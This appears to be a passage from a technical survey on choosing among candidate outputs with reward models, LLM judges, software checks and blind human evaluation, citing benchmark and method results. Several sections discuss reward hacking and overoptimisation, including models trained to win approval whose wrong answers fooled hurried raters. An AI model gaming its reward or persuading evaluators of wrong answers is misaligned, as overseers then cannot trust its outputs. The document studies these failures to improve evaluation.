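Takeovers are noisy labels because a driver may intervene too late or when the software's plan was fine. Copying the driver can therefore teach a planner to react late or to avoid reasonable manoeuvres. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to correct for this with a scorer that combines distance and human feedback. In normal driving, the scorer learns to prefer the candidate with the lowest ADE. For the six seconds before a takeover, the loss that teaches this preference gets a tenth of its usual weight, and a second loss pushes the score of the recorded path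 below those of the alternatives, which include the driver's correction moved earlier in time.

The team used the scorer to choose better training targets, not to select plans on the road. A candidate replaced the recorded path only before a takeover, and only if its score was clearly higher. After retraining with 11,162 recorded takeovers, the planner succeeded in 81.6% of simulated tests built from real scenes, compared with 70.9% before retraining and 75.3% for a version that imitated the recordings directly. The advantage over imitation suggests that the scorer found better targets than the recorded paths, but these figures do not separate the effect of the takeover signal from that of the earlier corrections.

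## Testing and combining selection signals

In the DriveTTO experiment, a wider search found better driving plans, but the scorer selected worse ones. A developer therefore has to test a selection signal on the choice the system will make, using the kind of candidates it will choose from.

### Why good average accuracy can hide bad choices

Researchers usually summarise a scorer's accuracy as its correlation with true quality, or as the share of pairs it orders correctly. But selection depends only on which candidate the scorer ranks first for a given prompt. The example below uses two made-up scorers and five answers to the same prompt.

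| Answer | True quality | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 7 | **9** |
| B | 0.50 | **8** | 3 |
| C | 0.45 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 0.40 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |

Scorer X orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and has a rank correlation of 0.9 with true quality. Scorer Y orders six correctly and has a correlation of 0.2. But X's one mistake is ranking B above A, the best answer, so it returns B, with a regret of 0.45. Y returns A, with no regret, because its mistakes are all among the other answers.

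If the model had not produced A, X would have returned the best remaining answer and Y would have returned D, with a regret of 0.10. A fair test therefore needs many prompts, and pools of the size the system will use.

Correlations computed across prompts can also be high for a scorer that cannot rank answers to the same prompt. Suppose 64% of the variance in quality comes from differences between prompts, because some questions are easier than others. A scorer that gives every answer the average quality for its prompt would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.64}=0.8$ with true quality, but it could only choose among answers to the same prompt at random. Regret and recovery avoid this problem because they compare candidates within each prompt.

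### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Measuring regret requires knowing the true quality of every candidate, so developers often use published benchmarks to narrow down the options. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five, the model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Here, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the right ones.

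To test whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models select responses, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from one language model, on seven sets of tasks. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the responses it chose. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

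The link was weaker for Ties and for Focus, which tests whether a response stays on topic. None of the seven tasks directly measured those skills. The benchmark also predicted results less well on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Results on those two tests were only loosely related to results on the other tasks.

A correlation of 0.87 accounts for about 76% of the variation among the reward models. These ranged from poor to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for choosing a shortlist than for ranking the top few. Its scores are also less useful for predicting training results. In 17 reinforcement-learning runs, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results dropped when the reward model and the model in training had different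 origins, even if the reward model had a high score.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a best-of-N test that is stricter than comparing pairs. Each item has one best response and at least two worse ones, and a reward model passes only if it ranks the best response above all the others. Scores averaged about 18 points below pairwise accuracy, and some models with equal pairwise accuracy had very different best-of-N scores. On questions about harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a reward model called ArmoRM both ordered about 66% of pairs correctly, but ArmoRM passed 49.7% of the best-of-N items and Gemini passed 29.9%.

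The way errors are distributed across prompts can produce such a gap. If its errors were independent, a model with 66% accuracy on pairs would score the best response above two worse ones 44% of the time and above three 29% of the time. ArmoRM did better than that, which suggests that its errors were concentrated on fewer prompts.

Zhou and colleagues also had reward models select among five responses on outside tests. The best-of-N scores generally predicted the results better than pairwise accuracy did. One weakness is that GPT-4 supplied the labels, which matched human choices in 75% to 78% of a sample of pairs. GPT-4o came first in the overall ranking, possibly in part because its preferences are similar to those of GPT-4, a closely related model.

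The evidence for Personalized RewardBench is much weaker. Ma and colleagues compared its ranking of reward models with how well the models selected among 16 responses, and found a rank correlation of 0.26. The correlation with results after reinforcement learning was 0.37. Two rival test sets had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But the comparison included only six reward models, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The benchmark may still measure personal fit well, but these results don't establish that it predicts how well a reward model selects responses.

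A benchmark is more useful when its subject matches the intended use. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 20 reward models select among 16 responses to questions that depend on local culture. Their own benchmark, written for ten cultures, predicted the results well, while a general benchmark translated into other languages predicted them only weakly.

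### Why the selector must not be the judge

Selecting by a score raises that score whether or not quality improves. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N with a method that gives up some reward for agreement among the candidates. Best-of-N scored higher on the reward model used for selection but usually lower on a separate one, so checking only the first score could lead a developer to choose the worse method.

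The judge should also differ from the selector in its training data and base model, since related translation metrics made the same mistakes. It also needs to be checked against human judgement on candidates of similar quality. Ma and colleagues used a language model as a separate judge and gave it each user's stated needs. The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were built to differ clearly, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would judge 16 similar candidates.

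Small details of a judge's instructions can change the reported result. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a test that kept the answers fixed and changed only the example "yes" and "no" verdicts in the judge's prompt. When most examples were "yes", measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one question-answering benchmark and 15.6 on another, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve. Using mostly "no" examples did not have this effect. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four sets of them, which removes the inflation but leaves the judge's verdicts on individual answers unreliable.

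### A blind human check

People are the usual final check, and they should not know which output the selector chose. A simple test has six steps:

1. Collect prompts from the intended use and keep them out of training and tuning. Decide in advance how many to use and what counts as better.
2. Generate one pool of candidates for each prompt. Take the selector's choice and, for comparison, either a random candidate or the current system's choice.
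3. Remove scores, model names and other clues about where each output came from, and show the two outputs in random order.
4. Give each pair to several raters, with the context and time they need to check facts. Ask which output is better, and ask separately about serious faults.
5. Show some pairs again later in the opposite order, to measure how consistent the raters are.
6. Combine the votes on each prompt into one result, because votes on the same pair are not independent.

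If two selection methods choose the same output for a prompt, the prompt counts as a tie and raters don't need to judge it. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. A 55% win rate over 100 prompts is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

The separate question about faults matters because a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are, which was also at issue in the dispute over squared error. Raters may prefer longer outputs, so the analysis should check whether the selector still wins when both outputs are about the same length.

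This test shows whether selection helps, but it doesn't measure regret, because raters see only two candidates from each pool. To estimate how much improvement remains possible, raters can judge every candidate in the pool for a small share of the prompts. Repeating the test at several pool sizes can also reveal a hacking threshold.

### Filtering before ranking

If software can check a requirement exactly, the system can discard every candidate that fails and return the remaining one with the highest reward. If none passes, it can draw more candidates or decline to answer. Adding the check to the reward as a bonus is less safe, because a high reward could then outweigh a violation. Selecting with DriveReward led to this kind of trade, with more progress but less safety. A reliable collision check before ranking would have prevented it.

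The evidence for filtering first is indirect. One part of RewardBench 2 tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A short program can check that rule perfectly, but the best reward model in Malik and colleagues' main results picked the compliant response only 66.3% of the time. Newer reward models may do better.

An incomplete check delays overoptimisation but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example with rare defective outputs, expected quality fell to 0.33 with 1,000 candidates. If a check removes 90% of the defective outputs and nothing else, expected quality is 0.81 with 1,000 remaining candidates but falls to 0.33 again with 10,000.

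Filtering fails when candidates can pass the check without meeting its purpose. Some of the wrong programs that misled student raters had passed every test the raters wrote. A check can also reject good outputs, such as an emergency swerve off the road.

### Combining several reward models

A system can combine several reward models by averaging the ranks they give each candidate, as in the translation experiments. A more cautious rule is to use the lowest score any model gives a candidate. For this rule, the system must first put the models' scores on one scale, for example by subtracting each model's average score over the pool and dividing by the spread of its scores.

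Averaging ranks and taking the minimum score can lead to different selections when only one model gives an answer a low score. Suppose two of three models rank an answer first and the third gives it a very low score because of a false claim. The answer may still have the best average rank, but its minimum score will probably rule it out.

The minimum works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models overrates 1% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, all three will overrate the same bad output in only one case in a million. If a tenth of each model's errors come from a weakness they all share, this rises to about one in a thousand. Using the minimum also makes it more likely that good outputs will be rejected. If each model independently underrates 5% of good outputs, about 14% of them will be underrated by at least one model.

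Averaging the ranks from different scorers improved the selected translations and images. In DriveTTO, adding a second scorer roughly cancelled the harm from a wider search. But adding a weak scorer can make selection worse. This probably happened on the second image benchmark, where one scorer ignored the prompt.

Reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Jinnai and colleagues cite. One likely reason is that the models share errors. Reward models built on the same language model can inherit the same values, so an ensemble should include different base models as well as different training data.

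### Adding agreement to the reward

Jinnai and colleagues' method, MBR-BoN, combines best-of-N with minimum Bayes risk selection. It picks

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y_i}\left[r(x,y_i)+\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}U(y_i,y_j)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $U$ is the similarity between two candidates and $\beta$ is the weight on agreement. With $\beta=0$ this is ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large $\beta$ it is minimum Bayes risk selection. The agreement term favours candidates that resemble the model's usual outputs, for which the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

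A penalty based on KL divergence depends on the probabilities of exact texts, so it can treat two sentences as very different when one has "I will" and the other "I'll". Jinnai and colleagues instead compare meaning by converting each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. $U$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction.

They tested MBR-BoN on three sets of requests, with up to 128 responses from each of two language models. The three reward models used for selection agreed only loosely with a fourth that served as the judge, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40. MBR-BoN beat both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk selection in most settings, mainly where the reward model agreed poorly with the judge.

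No people rated the outputs. Jinnai and colleagues also chose $\beta$ by testing many values against the same judge on separate prompts. This could have tuned MBR-BoN to the judge, and best-of-N had no such tuning, so MBR-BoN's advantage may be smaller in practice.

The best $\beta$ varied from 0.05 to 20 across reward models and datasets, partly because reward models use different scales. A developer therefore has to tune it for each use, though tuning on about ten prompts was enough to beat best-of-N.

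If every embedding has length 1, the similarity used in these experiments needs only one comparison per candidate, because a candidate's average similarity to the pool equals its similarity to the average embedding. The common objection that comparing every pair of candidates takes too much computation for large pools therefore does not apply here.

Favouring agreement is harmful when outputs near the middle of the pool are bad. In the obstacle example with four safe paths and one collision, each safe path has a reward of 4.6 and an average squared distance of 7.2 from the pool. The collision has a reward of 0 and an average squared distance of 3.2. If similarity is minus the squared distance, the weighted similarity is $4\beta$ higher for the collision than for each safe path, so the method selects the collision whenever $\beta$ is above 1.15. The method is therefore safer when good answers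 resemble one another.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model:

$$\text{score}=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2.$$

Here $T$ is the output of one of the reward model's internal layers, and $P$ is a smaller network that predicts it. The team trains $P$ on ordinary responses from the language model, without quality labels. Its predictions are good for similar responses and poor for unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

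Yu and colleagues trained $P$ on responses to school mathematics questions, then tested it on those and two harder sets. The table shows the accuracy of the answer selected from 512 candidates.

| Questions | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 80.3% | **81.1%** |
| Advanced mathematics | 8.5% | **11.9%** | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 1.7% | **22.1%** | 11.0% |

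On school mathematics, combining reward with the penalty was nearly ten points more accurate than using reward alone. Part of that gap arises because the comparison used a pool too large for reward alone. With each method at its best pool size, the combination reached 82.6% and reward alone 79.3%, so the advantage over a well-tuned best-of-N is about three points. The combination's accuracy still fell slightly in the largest pools.

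In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also ignored the required answer format, so some of the improvement may come from rejecting badly formatted answers, which a simple check could do with less computation. Comparing the penalty with such a check would show how much the penalty adds.

The predictor $P$ needs to be accurate, but it can be too accurate. Larger versions predicted the reward model's internal layer more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, probably because they also predicted unusual responses well. Using a network with random weights as $T$ worked much worse than using the reward model's own layer.

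On the two harder sets, the penalty alone beat the combination, so adding the reward model made selection worse. A penalty can't correct a reward model's errors on ordinary responses. It also can't distinguish a strange mistake from an original idea, so it is poorly suited to tasks where the best answer is unusual.

### Correcting a biased judge with human labels

A language model can judge thousands of outputs cheaply, and people can judge a few of them to measure its bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses a simple correction called *prediction-powered inference*. If the judge passes a share $\hat p$ of the outputs, the corrected estimate is

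$$\hat\theta=\hat p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j-Y_j),$$

where $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict on one of $m$ outputs that people also checked, $Y_j$ is the human verdict, and a pass counts as 1.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and both people and the judge grade another 200. Of those 200, the judge passes 32 that people fail and fails 8 that people pass. It therefore overstates the pass rate by 24 out of 200, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 68%. This estimate is right on average if the 200 outputs are a random sample from the same population as the 10,000.

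The human sample still limits its precision. If the judge disagrees with people on a share $d$ of outputs and has a net bias of $b$, the variance of the estimate from $n$ judged outputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{d-b^2}{m},$$

where $p$ is the judge's long-run pass rate. In this example the standard error is 3.1 points, hardly better than the 3.3 points from using the 200 human labels alone. If the judge disagreed with people on only 6% of outputs, with a net bias of 4 points, the standard error would be 1.8. A cheap judge therefore saves much human work only if it usually agrees with people.

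To evaluate a selector, people should check the outputs it selects. Suppose a judge scores long answers 10 points too high and short ones 10 points too low. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the errors average to zero, but if the selector chooses a long answer 90% of the time, the judge overrates the selected answers by 8 points on average.

This correction changes a reported average but can't improve selection, because subtracting the same amount from every candidate leaves their order unchanged. Improving selection requires corrections that differ between candidates. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's stated probabilities for many groups at once, a technique called *multicalibration*. For example, a judge might assign an 80% probability to people preferring an answer from its own model family when they prefer it only 60% of the time. In tests on human-preference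 benchmarks, the method reduced such errors and improved the judge's predictions. The paper's proof that accuracy improves holds only under certain conditions, so a developer still has to test the method.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on human and judge labels together. It treats each judge verdict as the human preference plus a bias that depends on features of the two answers. If the longer answer in every pair is also the better one, we can't tell from the data whether the judge prefers length or quality. The method therefore selects comparisons that separate the two.

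They tested it on records from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges, adding 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels.

| Training labels | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and judge labels, random comparisons | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Human and judge labels, comparisons chosen without allowing for judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
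| Human and judge labels, Du and colleagues' method | **1.99** | **58.27%** |

Regret here measures the loss against a reward model fitted to a separate set of human choices. Du and colleagues' method reduced it by 29% compared with the row above, but improved accuracy on human choices by only 0.06 points. A few hundred human labels were too noisy to use alone, and judge labels helped even when the comparisons were random.

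The method also needs more human data than those figures include, because it learned the judges' biases from 8,575 earlier human-labelled comparisons. In simulations with little earlier data, the method that ignored judge bias when choosing comparisons did better.

### Matching the signal to the task

A task can match more than one row of this table. If software can check an essential requirement, that check should come first, whichever signal ranks the remaining candidates.

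| Target available | Valid answers | Search | Cost of a mistake | Signal or combination | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One | Any size | Depends on the size of the miss | Pointwise error, with a formula that fits the cost | Three forecasters each came first under a different formula |
| Yes | Several | Any size | Any | Error to flag cases, people or a simulator to rank them | The planner with the lowest displacement error added hazards most often |
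| No | One short answer | Dozens | Low | Majority vote | Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 20.9% to 45.5% |
| No | Several | Small | Low | One reward model, tested in the same field | Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results |
| No | Several | About 100 | Moderate | Average rank across scorers that make different mistakes | Experts preferred translations selected by several metrics to greedy ones |
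| No | Several, but similar | About 100, with a weak reward model | Moderate | Reward plus agreement | Jinnai and colleagues found gains on a separate reward model |
| No | One | Hundreds | Moderate | Reward minus a penalty for unfamiliar outputs | Yu and colleagues raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% |
| No | Any number | Any size | High, with a rule that software can check | Hard check, then reward | The best reward model followed precise instructions only 66.3% of the time |
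| No | Several | A few candidates | High, with no such rule | Several qualified raters with time to check | Hurried readers approved 65% to 70% of wrong answers from models trained to win approval |
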